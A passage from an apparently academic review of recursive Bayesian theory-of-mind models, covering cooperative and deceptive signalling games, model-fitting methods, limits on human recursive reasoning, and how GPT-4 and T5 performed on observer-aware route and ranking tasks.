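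Adults don't always announce a demonstration, so an observer may also have to infer whether they are giving one. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer who was unsure whether the player was communicating. It assigned a higher probability to communication when it watched people who were showing a partner something.

### When the actor wants to mislead

Suppose Carol is going for a burger but wants David to think she is having coffee. The observer's equation stays the same, but Carol now weighs each route in the actor's equation by how strongly David would believe she is going for coffee. If David reasons at order 1, she favours the main road, because it leaves him leaning toward coffee.

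If David suspects that Carol is deceiving him, he should discount what he sees. At order 2, an honest burger eater takes the side street 66% of the time and an honest coffee drinker 21%. For deceptive actors, these figures are reversed. If David is sure that Carol is honest, seeing her take the side street makes him about three-quarters sure that she is going to the burger restaurant. If he thinks there is a one in four chance that she is deceiving him, he is only 63% sure. At one in two, her route gives him no information about where she is going, and above that he should treat the side street as evidence that she wants coffee.

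If Carol always deceives David and he always knows it, the chain no longer settles, because each keeps undoing the other's last adjustment. When David sees her take the side street, his belief in the burger restaurant is above 80% at order 1, about 25% at order 3, nearly 75% at order 5, and about 25% again at order 7.

*Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) damps this cycle by having each player face a mixture of opponents who respond at random, reason one step, or reason further. The mixture makes the model a cognitive hierarchy instead of a chain.

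Their game uses a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten, sees that *k* of them are red, and reports a number *k*\*. The receiver accepts the report or challenges it. The values of a challenge and of a report are

$$V_R(\text{challenge} \mid k^*) \propto \sum_k U_R(\text{challenge}, k^*, k)\, P_S(k^* \mid k)\, P(k)$$

$$V_S(k^* \mid k) \propto \sum_r U_S(r, k^*, k)\, P_R(r \mid k^*)$$

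where *r* is the receiver's response and *U* is a player's payoff. The last two factors in the first line are the top of Bayes' rule, just as in David's inference. What has changed is that each side multiplies by its own payoff, and the payoffs conflict.

If the receiver accepts, the sender gets a point for each reported red marble and the receiver gets a point for each blue one. If the receiver catches a lie, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. If the receiver challenges a true report, the receiver loses 5 points and the sender still scores the report. Players tried to win by as many points as possible. A sender who draws 4 red marbles and reports 4 ends up 2 points behind if the receiver accepts. Reporting 7 puts the sender 4 points ahead if the receiver accepts and 10 behind if the receiver challenges, so lying is better than an accepted true report as long as the receiver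 challenges less than 43% of the time. The receiver should challenge a report of 7 if it is more than 26% likely to be a lie.

In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds, alternating between the two roles, against a computer they believed was a person. Oey and colleagues varied how many marbles in the box were red. They also reversed the payoffs for some students, so that senders gained from blue marbles and wanted to report low numbers.

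| Red marbles in the box | Average lie after drawing 5 red, if senders gain from red | Report that receivers challenged least, if senders gain from red | The same, if senders gain from blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 2.52 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 4.59 | 7.05 |

Senders told bigger lies when the box made big numbers plausible. They also lied more often when the truth was bad for them. A sender who lied only by an amount that felt comfortable would do neither, and one who expected random challenges would have no reason to adjust lies to the box.

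Receivers discounted reports as David should. With half the marbles red, the most likely draw is 5 red, but the report they trusted most was under 4 when senders gained from red and nearly 7 when senders gained from blue. They may not have needed much recursion for this, because simply distrusting self-serving claims would shift their judgments in the same direction.

In the table, when the box was 20% red, the average lie after drawing 5 was slightly below 5, even though under-reporting could never help the sender. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including slips, and estimated these averages from a fitted line.

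The second experiment separated what senders believed from what they thought receivers believed. The receiver saw the marbles only through a window, which might show mostly red when the whole box was mostly blue. The sender saw both the window and the whole box. Among 258 students, the size of the lies depended far more on the view through the window than on the full box (effect sizes of 0.119 and 0.003). This is the study's best evidence that people design lies for a particular audience, though senders' estimates of what the receiver believed were biased toward what they themselves could see.

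Oey and colleagues conclude that both liars and detectors reason at level 2 or higher in game theorists' numbering, and that the data do not establish an upper limit. Switching roles every round may have prompted participants to think about the other player more than they normally would.

The sender in this game can see everything the receiver sees, but liars usually can't. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke, in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, propose that in the usual case people consider what private information the receiver might have. Cooperative actors have the same difficulty, since Carol doesn't really know what David takes for granted.

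### When the two start from different tables

Wang, Wang and colleagues define common ground as the inputs to the chain, which are the prior over hypotheses, the route prior and the likelihood matrix. Two people will never agree on these exactly, so the theory would be no use for describing real communication if a slight disagreement could produce completely different plans.

If the scaling converges for both parties, the limits of their two chains provably approach each other as one party's inputs approach the other's. If the likelihood matrix also has no zeros, the limit changes smoothly with the inputs, so someone who discovers a discrepancy can estimate the corrected plan with a linear adjustment instead of starting again. In simulations, this adjustment helped modestly when the priors were wrong and a great deal when the likelihoods were wrong.

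Other simulations compared the full recursion with a version that stops after one step. Wang, Wang and colleagues generated random tables of 100 signals by 100 meanings, then altered 3% of the entries for one party only, adding to each an amount that ranged up to the size of the table's largest entry. As the alterations grew, the cooperative index fell further for the one-step version than for the full recursion. The full recursion's advantage also increased with the size of the table, from 25 rows to 400.

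This is a slight problem for the theory as a description of people, since the short versions often fit human behaviour best. Real disagreements may also differ from random changes to 3% of a table. If David has never heard of the burger restaurant, his table lacks a whole column, so a theorem about small changes to the entries doesn't apply.

Communication becomes unstable when selection is greedy (a high λ), because two people with nearly identical tables can disagree about which pairing of signals and meanings is best. Suppose both roads suit both lunches almost equally well, but Carol thinks the side street suggests burgers very slightly more than the main road does, and David thinks it suggests them very slightly less. Her cross ratio is 1.21 and his is the inverse. At λ = 1, Carol takes the side street 52% of the time when she is getting a burger, and David reads it as 48% likely to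 mean a burger. Both probabilities are close to 50%, so the disagreement does almost no harm. At λ = 20, she takes it 87% of the time and he reads it as 13% likely to mean a burger. His average belief in the truth is then 23%, compared with 50% if he ignored her route and 77% if they both used her table.

The same pattern appeared in simulations with 50-by-50 tables. Raising λ from 0.1 to 40 widened the gap between pairs who shared a table and pairs who did not. The damage was worse when the original entries were nearly equal, because a small change is then more likely to alter which pairing ranks highest.

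### Would people do better to ask what they would agree on?

Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, think the whole recursive approach is wrong for coordination. In their example, an author hands someone a copy of the author's new book, which could be a present or something to admire and give back. The recipient has to work out what the author intends. But the author has to predict how the recipient will take it, and that depends on what the recipient thinks the author intends. A hint doesn't resolve this circularity, because they would have to agree on what the hint means.

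A modeller can stop the recursion after a few steps, but one objection is that the answer then depends on the rule used at the lowest level. If two people had a rule good enough to produce coordination, they could both apply it directly and skip the recursion. The alternative is to look for beliefs and actions that are consistent with each other, but there are usually many such solutions.

They are right about the equations of cooperative inference, because any table with the required row and column totals solves both equations. On Carol's street with equal priors, the side street means a burger in one solution, coffee in another, and nothing in a third.

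Chater and colleagues instead propose virtual bargaining, in which both people work out what they would agree on if they could discuss it, and then do that. Their example is a small square table by the sea, where two people have to sit opposite each other. One chair has a perfect view and the chair facing it has none. The two side chairs have a partial view. A standard theory of bargaining, due to John Nash, picks the option with the largest product of the two people's gains. Suppose a full view is worth 5, a partial view 3, no view 1, and a failure to agree 0. The side chairs give 3 × 3 = 9 and the other pair gives 5 × 1 = 5, so both people take the side chairs. If one of them hasn't seen the sea for years and values the full view at 12, the other pair gives 12 × 1 = 12, and that person takes the chair with the perfect view.

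This works only if both know about the long absence and each knows that the other knows. If they have merely looked each other up in private, a dash for the good chair will seem rude, even though both understand the reason for it. Chater and colleagues argue that people get such common ground directly from things like a public announcement or an object in plain view, rather than by building up layers of beliefs about beliefs.

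"Imagined we" models start from a similar idea but keep more of the Bayesian framework. *Intuitive Signaling Through an "Imagined We"*, by Stacy, Zhao and colleagues, treats a signal as a rational action that should maximise the two people's shared utility, and the receiver interprets it using Bayesian theory of mind. The model outperformed several baselines in simulations of a new task. So reasoning as a group is compatible with inverse planning, and Chater and colleagues themselves suggest applying inverse planning to the pair as a single agent.

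The recursive modellers' best reply comes from Ho and colleagues, who argue that the lowest level is not an arbitrary rule, because ordinary purposeful action already has an interpretation. Carol's side street suggests a burger because of where the restaurants are, and anybody who can plan a walk can work that out. At order 0 she usually stays on the main road, so the recursion adds something that the lowest level lacks. The many solutions are also less of a problem than they seem, because the chain starts from one particular likelihood matrix, and two people who share that matrix and the priors arrive at the same solution.

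That makes the explanation depend on the shared matrix, and virtual bargaining needs common ground just as much. The objection is also narrower than its title suggests, because Chater and colleagues exempt cases where one person merely interprets another, as in the food truck example, and highly competitive cases, where the aim is to outwit the other side rather than reach an understanding.

It applies most strongly when ordinary action gives no clue. If both roads suit both lunches equally well, every entry in Carol's matrix is the same, and with equal priors the entries stay equal however many times they are scaled. She and David could communicate perfectly if they both understood the side street to mean a burger, but recursion can't produce that shared understanding. Virtual bargaining has a smaller gap of the same kind, because it sends both diners to the side chairs without settling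 who takes which.

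## How are these models fitted to human behaviour, and what can a fit show?

In the examples so far, Carol's behaviour followed from a given order and given priors. A researcher who has watched real people instead starts with the routes they took and estimates the order and parameters that best account for those routes.

### From six trips to an order

Suppose that in the three-route example Carol prefers X and makes six trips, taking Detour four times and Short twice. At order 0 she takes Detour with probability 0.2 and Short with probability 0.8. At order 2, with equal route priors, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Her exact sequence of trips therefore has these probabilities:

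$$\text{order 0: } 0.2^4 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.001 \qquad\qquad \text{order 2: } 0.6^4 \times 0.4^2 \approx 0.021$$

They are the likelihoods of the two orders. Both are small because any particular sequence of six trips is improbable, so only their ratio matters. That ratio is about 20 to 1 in favour of order 2. Someone who had thought the two orders equally likely should now be about 95% sure of order 2.

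Maximum likelihood fitting makes the same comparison across all the values of a parameter and keeps the value under which the observed choices are most probable. If Detour is one step longer than Short, an order-2 actor with cost sensitivity α takes it with probability

$$P(\text{Detour} \mid X) = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,e^{\alpha}}$$

For someone who took Detour on two trips out of six, the likelihood is highest when this probability is one third, which gives α = ln 3, or about 1.1. Models with several parameters usually have no such formula. A program can instead use gradient-based estimation, which starts from a guess, works out which small change would raise the likelihood fastest, makes that change and repeats.

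Carol's six trips are much less useful for telling the higher orders apart. Their likelihood is 0.0207 at order 2, 0.0213 at order 4 and 0.0219 in the limit. If she is at order 2, it takes about eight trips on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against order 0, but about 300 to reach the same odds against the limit. With choices like these, an estimate can't be much more precise than "order 2 or higher".

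### Two reasons to take the short route

The 20 to 1 ratio assumed equal route priors. Now suppose that an order-2 actor's route prior favours Short over Detour by six to one. If she prefers X, her weights are 0.667 × 6 = 4 for Short and 1 × 1 = 1 for Detour, so she takes Short 80% of the time and Detour 20%. She has thought about David and still usually takes the short route. An order-0 actor, who has never thought about him, takes each route just as often. We couldn't tell the two actors apart however many trips to X we observed, which statisticians call an identification problem. Seeing someone take the short route therefore isn't enough by itself to determine their order.

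Trips to the other restaurant, Y, may help tell the two actors apart. An order-0 actor takes Short on 40% of her trips to Y. If Other is as long as Detour, an order-2 actor with the same dislike of walking takes Short on 67% of hers. But they differ only because the modeller has tied the route prior to length. If the prior can take any values, setting it to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) makes the order-2 actor match the order-0 actor for both kinds of customer. Those values are the route frequencies at order 0, and with that prior the actor's step undoes the observer's.

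A better remedy is to have people make the same walk when nobody is watching. Ho and colleagues came close to this by asking one group to do a task and another to demonstrate it. Both groups presumably disliked long walks equally, so a difference between their paths suggests that the observer had an effect.

### What the 2024 fit supports

Wang and colleagues had 75 people choose routes to a restaurant. Each person solved one puzzle of each of the four types, then two more after a worked example, for a total of 450 choices. The researchers used gradient-based maximum likelihood to fit the model to each individual, to the human average and to language models. They also mapped how likely the choices were at different values of α and β, holding θ and δ at the values from their example puzzle.

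Participants varied widely, but most favoured Hybrid. This rules out the idea that people simply minimise steps, since a shorter route was always available. It also shows that the model can describe most participants' choices with some setting of its parameters. But the instructions told people to signal their preference early and clearly, so the result concerns what they can do when asked, not how often they consider an observer unprompted.

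The scatter is harder to interpret, because six choices reveal little about one person. If Carol takes Detour on four trips out of six, the standard 95% confidence interval for her underlying rate runs from 22% to 96%. Imagine 75 identical walkers, all at order 2 and all with α = 0, who each take Detour with probability 0.6. After six trips each, chance alone would spread them out roughly like this:

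| Detours in six trips | Walkers out of 75 | Best-fitting α (not allowed below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 41 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.10 |
| 0 or 1 | 3 | 2.01 or more |

Nearly half of them would seem to dislike long walks, although none do. The 2024 fit was harder than this one because it involved estimating four parameters from the same number of choices. The scatter in its estimates could come from real differences between people, chance, or both.

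The table is a small version of a check called parameter recovery, in which the researcher simulates people with known parameters, fits the model to their choices and sees whether the fit recovers those parameters. Wang and colleagues report neither parameter recovery nor a test of held-out prediction, such as fitting each person's first four choices and predicting the last two.

They also don't compare the model with a rival account of people's choices. An obvious one is that people have a fixed taste in routes. The same four styles recur in every puzzle, so someone might like routes that begin by stepping away from Y, without considering what David would infer. A fixed-taste model would need only three parameters to reproduce the overall share of each style exactly, while the recursive model has four. The recursive model could still do better by predicting how choices vary from puzzle to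 puzzle. Choices did differ sharply between the four puzzle types, which a fixed taste cannot explain, but they don't report whether the recursive model predicts those differences.

The fit also doesn't establish the order at which people reason. Wang and colleagues estimated the parameters and demonstrated the model at order 2, but did not compare the likelihoods of different orders. They infer that people reason at order 2 or higher from people's preference for Hybrid, the route that Wang and colleagues associate with all four abilities.

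Anyone comparing orders would first have to settle whether order 0 in these puzzles means the likelihood matrix or the route prior. The algorithm starts from the matrix, which in this task already measures how strongly each route signals, but its output lists the route prior first. In the made-up puzzle with four routes, when only early signals count, an actor who followed the matrix would take Avoidant 55% of the time and Shortest 9%. With α at 0.5, an actor who followed the route prior would take Shortest 53% of the time and Avoidant 7%. Only the second actor resembles someone walking to lunch without thinking about David. If order 0 means the matrix, a preference for a telling route could already appear at order 0.

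### Choosing between models

Comparing each model's best fit favours flexible models, because they can bend to accommodate accidents in the data. Take a model on which Carol picks Detour with some fixed probability *q*, and every value of *q* is equally plausible beforehand. Its best value, two thirds, gives her original six trips a likelihood of 0.0219, slightly above the 0.0207 of order 2 with equal route priors. Averaging over all the values of *q* gives a different result:

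$$\int_0^1 q^4 (1-q)^2 \, dq = \frac{1}{105} \approx 0.0095$$

This average is the model evidence. It is less than half the figure for order 2 because the flexible model could have fitted almost any behaviour, and so gave no particular behaviour a high probability.

Bayesian model selection compares models by their evidence. To estimate depth, researchers mostly use a version called random-effects selection, which allows different people to follow different models. Suppose nine people's choices each favour order 2 by 3 to 1, and a tenth person's favour order 0 by a million to 1. Multiplying the evidence across all ten people would favour order 0 for everybody by about 50 to 1. The random-effects method instead estimates how common each model is in the population, so the tenth person counts as one exception. It also gives an exceedance probability, which is the probability that a particular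 model is the most common one.

In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues used this method on a problem at order 1. In 16 pairs of men, one man bet on blue or green while the other, who had better information, held up a card to advise him. The adviser's pay rewarded him for helping at some points and for misleading at others. Each player made 192 bets, and the researchers compared 12 models of how he learned. In the best model, the player tracked both how reliable the advice was and how quickly the adviser's intentions were changing.

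The fitted estimates also predicted the players' scores on a questionnaire about empathy and perspective-taking, and their explicit ratings of the adviser. If the model fitted the bets only because it was flexible, we would not expect its estimates to predict either. The 2024 fit has no comparable check.

### Hide and seek in a casino

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, estimated the depth of people's recursive reasoning. Twenty-six people played hide and seek, guessing in each round whether a hider was behind a wall or a tree. They also played a casino game, guessing which of two slot machines would pay. They had 1.3 seconds for each choice. The setting led people to believe that the hiders were other participants in the room, but in both games they played against the same set of computer programs.

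One program chose at random with a 65% bias toward one option. The other three learned from the player's moves. The level-0 program predicted the player's next move from past moves, without attributing any beliefs to the player. The level-1 program assumed the player was predicting its moves in the same way. The level-2 program also had to work out from play whether the player was at level 0 or level 1. These levels, like others used in games, correspond only loosely to chain orders.

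Across the four opponents, people guessed correctly just under 31 times out of 60 at hide and seek and just over 29 times in the casino, a small but statistically clear difference. It was largest against the level 1 program. The framing made no difference against the random program, which counts against the explanation that people tried harder when they thought they had a human opponent.

Devaine and colleagues then compared 14 models of each person's choices. The exceedance probability was close to 100% for the models with theory of mind in hide and seek, and 96% for the models without it in the casino. Among the hide-and-seek players, level 2 was about twice as common as level 1, and level 3 was almost absent. The deeper models had no more free parameters than the shallow ones, so flexibility can't explain why level 2 did well.

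The researchers also checked whether their method could identify the right model. It sometimes confused players who learn longer sequences with players who repeat winning moves and switch after losing, so the researchers treat the choice among the casino models as tentative.

The framing comparison also has a problem, because hide and seek always came first and people may have been tired by the time they played the casino game. They may also have assumed that slot machines don't respond to the player. Devaine and colleagues concede that people might have done better in the casino game if someone had warned them about a hidden rule.

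### Why twenty-four moves are better than two

Hide and seek is a form of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. An earlier study of this game, by Harmen de Weerd and others, also used Bayesian model selection. Many of the children and adults who took part appeared to use theory of mind, but the method often classified players as merely reacting to the previous round.

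Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge, in *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, suggest that strategies are hard to tell apart when players have only two possible moves. They switched to the Mod game, in which two players each pick a number from 1 to 24. A player scores by picking the number one above the opponent's, and 1 counts as one above 24.

The difference is easy to see with simplified players who remember only the last round and assume the opponent is exactly one level below them. In the Mod game column below, the player has just chosen 15 and the opponent 4.

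| Level | Seeker's next move in hide and seek | Next number in the Mod game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where the hider just was | 5 |
| 1 | Where the seeker did not just look | 17 |
| 2 | Where the hider just wasn't | 7 |
| 3 | Where the seeker just looked | 19 |
| 4 | Where the hider just was | 9 |

At level 0, the player expects the opponent to choose 4 again, and so chooses 5. At level 1, the player expects the opponent to predict another 15 and choose 16, and so chooses 17. All five levels give different numbers. Hide and seek has only two places to choose from, so a single move can separate the levels into at most two groups, and level 4 makes exactly the same moves as level 0. Real players remember more than one round and aren't sure of the opponent's level, so long sequences of moves can reveal differences that the table doesn't show.

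Veltman and colleagues fitted eight strategies to people's play, four of them without theory of mind. People adjusted their level of theory of mind to that of the computer opponent. Those who knew they were playing against level 2 and level 3 programs used levels up to 4, and scored higher as a result. The method could not have detected levels above 4 because the comparison didn't include any.

That is surprisingly deep, but the identification problem arises here too. In the simplified version, a level 3 opponent always moves four places on from its own last number. Someone who has only noticed the steps of four can win by choosing five above that number, which is exactly what a level 4 player would do. Veltman and colleagues point out one such match, between a level 0 player who learns only from the last round and a player who always goes one above the opponent's last number. Their eight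 strategies do include some that add a fixed number, but such a strategy differs from a deep one only when the deep player also learns from earlier rounds or is unsure of the opponent's level.

Researchers have also estimated recursion depth from people's movements. In a virtual-reality experiment presented in 2025, participants walked through one of two doors while avoiding a virtual person who might be heading for the same one. The researchers used participants' choices, confidence and walking paths to estimate a depth of one level with probability 80% and two levels with probability 20%, which is shallower than the estimates from either game.

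### Where does Gran think the picture is?

Tests with stories long suggested that people could go much deeper than this. A participant reads about several characters and answers questions about what one thinks another thinks a third thinks. Most adults seemed to manage four or five nested mental states, and a sizeable minority six to eight. Studies of speech and writing, however, find almost no clauses nested more than two or three deep, and in economic games most people reason one or two steps ahead.

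Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, found a flaw in the story tests. One question, about a man who leaves a shopping list at home, nests nine mental states, and the correct answer is "false". A reader who follows only part of the chain can start from either end and stop after one to eight steps, which gives 16 shortened questions. The answer to 14 of them is also "false". Someone who reasons two steps deep can therefore give the same answer as someone who reasons nine steps deep, just as Carol's short route fits both order 0 and order 2.

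Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which stopping early usually gives a wrong answer. In one, a boy's drawing moves from a box to a bush, then under the car, and then around the house, while family members come and go. The reader has to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. Readers chose from seven answers, and the story stayed on the screen, so they didn't have to memorise it.

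| Questions with five nested mental states | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original stories | 80% |
| New stories, first study | 17% |
| New stories, second study | 15% |
| New stories, second study, with a £10 bonus and help | 45% |
| Guessing | 14% |

A smaller bonus in the first study made no clear difference. In the second, people with the larger bonus were also encouraged to take their time, allowed to use pen and paper, and given questions that built up from one mental state to five, so we can't tell which of these changes helped. Even then, most people answered correctly on both stories only when the questions involved one or two nested mental states.

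The new stories may also be harder because they contain more changes of viewpoint and one is much longer than the originals. But following only the first three or four steps of the chain still gave the right answer, so the scores may be too high.

Part of the difficulty is the number of possibilities. Wilson and colleagues count the combinations of beliefs that a reader might have to consider, with *A* people, *L* things each could believe and *R* levels of nesting:

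$$N = AL\,(AL - L)^{R-1}$$

With two people and two hiding places, there are 4 possibilities at level 1 and 64 at level 5. With three people and two possible beliefs, there are 393,216 at level 9. Nobody has to consider every combination to answer a single question, but the task grows this fast for a person who can't simplify it.

At order 2, Carol has to represent only two nested mental states: David's belief, and her own wish as the content of that belief. Most people can do this, so Wilson and colleagues' results do not conflict with the order-2 account of the restaurant routes. But the results make it unlikely that people approach the chain's limit by reasoning through each order.

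### Deep in one task and shallow in another

Studies disagree partly because of how they measure depth of reasoning. The original story questions made people's reasoning look deeper than it was, because shallow reasoning could also produce the right answer. A game with two moves can make reasoning look shallower than it is if a simple reaction to the last round describes a thoughtful player's moves just as well. The estimated depth also depends on which strategies the researcher includes.

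People's reasoning seems to change with the task. Devaine and colleagues had participants play the same programs twice, once as hide and seek against a supposed human opponent and once as slot machines in a casino. Participants' choices fitted models with theory of mind only when they thought they were playing a person, though they still had the ability when they played the slot machines. After the experiment, most said they had adapted to their opponent in hide and seek and looked for patterns over time in the casino.

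The steps between levels also differ in difficulty, so a person could easily reach level 4 in the Mod game and fail at level 3 in the story about the drawing. Each new level in the game repeats the same simple operation, going one above what the opponent will choose, and the player soon finds out whether the guess was right. In the story, each new level adds a different person who missed a different part of the action. Devaine and colleagues found no relation between success at hide and seek and performance on seven other tests, including one of working memory, and they suggest that a choice made in about a second relies on intuition. Someone answering Wilson and colleagues' questions, by contrast, has to keep five viewpoints apart deliberately.

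Planning for an observer may also be easier than seeing through someone else's plan. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues had people play suspects who steal a snack and detectives who identify the thief from the traces left behind. A naive suspect takes the shortest path, while a sophisticated one also tries to avoid being accused. Suspects changed their behaviour when they had a detective to mislead, much as the model predicted. Detectives were uncertain when they judged deceptive suspects, which the researchers take as a sign of limits on recursive reasoning. The detective's task takes one more step of reasoning than the suspect's, because the detective has to imagine the suspect imagining how a path will look. Ho and colleagues found a similar imbalance with cooperative demonstrations, where observers benefited more from the demonstrator's effort to communicate than from knowing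 about that effort.

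## How do systems that learn patterns handle the same tasks?

Every model so far explicitly includes David. To calculate Carol's plan at order 2, the modeller first writes a table of what David would believe after each route, which anybody can inspect. Nobody writes such a table for a neural network, because training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match its data. The trained network may compute something like David's beliefs to reach an answer, or it may do something quite different.

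Suppose a network has learned from thousands of lunchtime walks that people who take the side street end up with a burger. On David's street, its predictions are as accurate as his. If the café and the burger restaurant swap locations, David can work out that the side street now suggests coffee, but the network will keep predicting a burger until someone retrains it. The network relies on a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives correct answers without the inference the task is meant to test.

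Explicit models can also contain ready-made answers, as the 2024 likelihood for the food trucks does, but a reader can see which rankings that likelihood rules out and why.

### GPT-4 and the food trucks

Wang and colleagues gave their puzzles to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4, three OpenAI language models current in 2023. The models got the same text as 44 of the 75 human participants. The other 31 also got pictures. The text showed the campus as a grid of letters and listed Bob's position at every step, the trucks in view and the trucks he had seen so far.

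The researchers scored each answer separately on whether it named the right favourite, correctly ordered the four trucks that came, and got the whole ranking right, including the missing truck. In the table, the first figure is accuracy without an example and the second is accuracy after one worked example.

| | Favourite | Four trucks that came | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59% → 55% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
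| GPT-4-Turbo | 66% → 68% | 60% → 67% | 10% → 27% |
| GPT-4 | 72% → 91% | 64% → 46% | 21% → 41% |
| People, text | 75% → 84% | 70% → 75% | 48% → 64% |
| People, images | 74% → 87% | 61% → 81% | 43% → 67% |

GPT-4 was nearly as good as people at naming the favourite, and better than them once it was given an example. It was much worse at the full ranking. But the example made it worse at ordering the four trucks that came, which would be surprising if it had understood the explanation.

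The example was a previsited path, on which Bob walks back to a truck he had passed, and it came with the reasoning spelled out. Accuracy on the full ranking for each type of path shows what GPT-4 took from this. (The last column is rounded to the nearest ten.)

| Path | People, text, no example | People, text, one example | GPT-4, one example | GPT-4, one example of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
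| Intermediate | 63% | 66% | 33% | 80% |
| Last | 28% | 46% | 0% | 50% |
| Previsited | 54% | 86% | 92% | 30% |

With one example, GPT-4 did better than people on paths like the one it had just seen, but got every Last path wrong. When it had an example of each of the three types, its accuracy on previsited paths fell from 92% to about 30%, though it did far better on the other two types. A person who had worked out why Bob turned back wouldn't forget the reason after reading two other examples. These results are good evidence that GPT-4 was matching puzzles to examples, and that it matched them badly when it had several to choose from.

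People had most trouble with the Last paths, not the previsited ones. The correct answer to a Last path leaves the missing truck's rank open, but the question asked for a preference among all five foods, which may have tempted people to assign it a specific rank.

Wang and colleagues contrast GPT-4's narrow gains with people's ability to generalise, but their own statistical tests make the contrast less sharp. Among people who had only text, the improvement was statistically clear only on previsited paths, the type shown in the example. People who had pictures also improved clearly on intermediate paths. But each person solved only two puzzles after the example, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement on the other types.

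### Choosing a route for David

In the restaurant-route task, people mostly favoured the Hybrid route. The GPT-4 models strongly favoured the Shortest route, and GPT-4 also often chose the Reversed route, which goes to restaurant Y first.

In a side test on 20 puzzles, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could also process the pictures, chose Shortest ten times, Reversed seven times, Avoidant twice and Hybrid once. People chose Hybrid half the time. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4V behaved much as GPT-4 did with text alone, so the lack of pictures doesn't seem to explain the gap between GPT-4 and people.

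A worked example did not help GPT-4 with the routes. The researchers write that people chose Shortest less often after the example, but their tests found no clear change in people's choices (p = 0.42 with text and 0.99 with images).

Fitting the recursive model to these choices placed people and GPT-4 in different regions of the parameter map. The human average fell where the model predicts Hybrid, and GPT-4 fell where it predicts a mixture of Shortest and Reversed. The fit summarizes how their choices differ, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 computed anything resembling the model, since a model can describe behavior without describing the process that produced it.

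### What the small network learned

Wang and colleagues tested whether shortcuts could solve the puzzles by training T5, a much smaller language model, directly on them. They removed the task description and kept the bare grid, the list of positions, and the record of what was in view and in memory. T5 learned to produce the ranking from this input.

| Path types in training | Intermediate | Last | Previsited |
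|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 92.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Intermediate and previsited | 81.3% | 0% | 95.8% |
| Previsited only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Intermediate only | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With all three types in training, T5 averaged 96.6%, well above people. On a type it had never seen, it scored zero.

The puzzle text suggests how this could happen. The final line of each record lists the trucks in the order Bob saw them, followed by the one he picked. If the list has fewer than four trucks, the path is intermediate and the picked truck goes first. If it has four and he picked the last one, that truck goes ahead of the other three and the missing truck stays unplaced. If he picked an earlier one, the missing truck goes first and the picked truck second. These three rules answer every puzzle without referring to a person who wants food.

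These rules would explain both the high scores and the zeros, though nobody has shown that T5 used exactly these. Each path type has its own form of answer. A network trained only on previsited paths gets no examples of answers that leave the missing truck unplaced, so nothing in its training would lead it to produce one.

People did well on unfamiliar paths, and Wang and colleagues take the difference between people and T5 as a sign of what T5 lacks. The comparison is unfair because people read instructions about a student looking for lunch and already knew a lot about lunch, while T5 was given strings of letters with the story deliberately removed.

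T5 learned to label the restaurant routes by style and was right 94.9% of the time, so a system can distinguish the four styles even when its task doesn't involve what they communicate. In a harder version, it labelled all four routes in a puzzle in order, where guessing would succeed one time in 24. It got 92% right when its training included all four puzzle types. When one type was left out, its accuracy on that type fell to between 36% and 66%, except for Type I, where it was still 94%.

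A system could in principle succeed at the task by learning to pick whichever route looks like a Hybrid. But GPT-4 hardly ever picked Hybrid, so it had very little success that this shortcut could explain.

### Do these results put GPT-4 at order 0?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the GPT models show social intelligence only at order 0, compared with order 2 or higher for people. But the food-truck task starts at order 1, because ranking Bob's trucks from his walk requires an inference. Placing GPT-4 at order 0 on that task would mean attributing all of its correct rankings to shortcuts. The results with several examples make that plausible for some of them. T5's results add little evidence about GPT-4, because T5 was a small network trained on hundreds of solved puzzles with the story removed, while GPT-4 had the story and no such training from the researchers.

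The order-0 verdict on GPT-4's route choices depends on its preference for the Shortest route, but an order-2 actor who dislikes walking also takes that route. The Reversed route is a bigger problem for the verdict because, by the study's own scheme, it reveals perspective switching and counterfactual reasoning, so a system that often chooses it should rank above order 0.

Reversed choices may not be evidence of perspective switching, though. In a sample puzzle from the study, Carol's possible routes are 5, 5, 7 and 11 steps long. Both five-step routes pass through restaurant Y, because Y lies on the way to X. One of them is labeled Shortest and the other Reversed. A chooser that only counted steps would be equally likely to take either, so half the time it would appear to be switching perspectives. If many of the 500 puzzles are like this, GPT-4's mixture of Shortest and Reversed choices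 could reflect only a preference for short routes.

The fitted parameters also don't show whether GPT-4 plans for David. The regions on the parameter map come from the model at order 2, so GPT-4's place on it corresponds to an actor who plans for David but weighs cost and urgency differently from people.

GPT-4 may also have had trouble with the map. It was given ready-made routes, so it did not have to plan on a grid, but recognizing that a list of coordinates passes close to Y takes some of the same skill. GPT-4 probably did not just overlook David, because the prompt described him as an observer who could infer the preference and made signalling to him the primary goal.

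The 2024 results show that a language model from 2023 was worse than people at full rankings, rarely chose the route people preferred, and copied examples too closely. They do not establish the model's order.

### Moving people around to change what they believe

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these two tasks with newer models. The task most similar to the food-truck task is a walk among open and closed restaurants in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), which combines language models with explicit inference. The closest recent evidence on an actor's task comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026).

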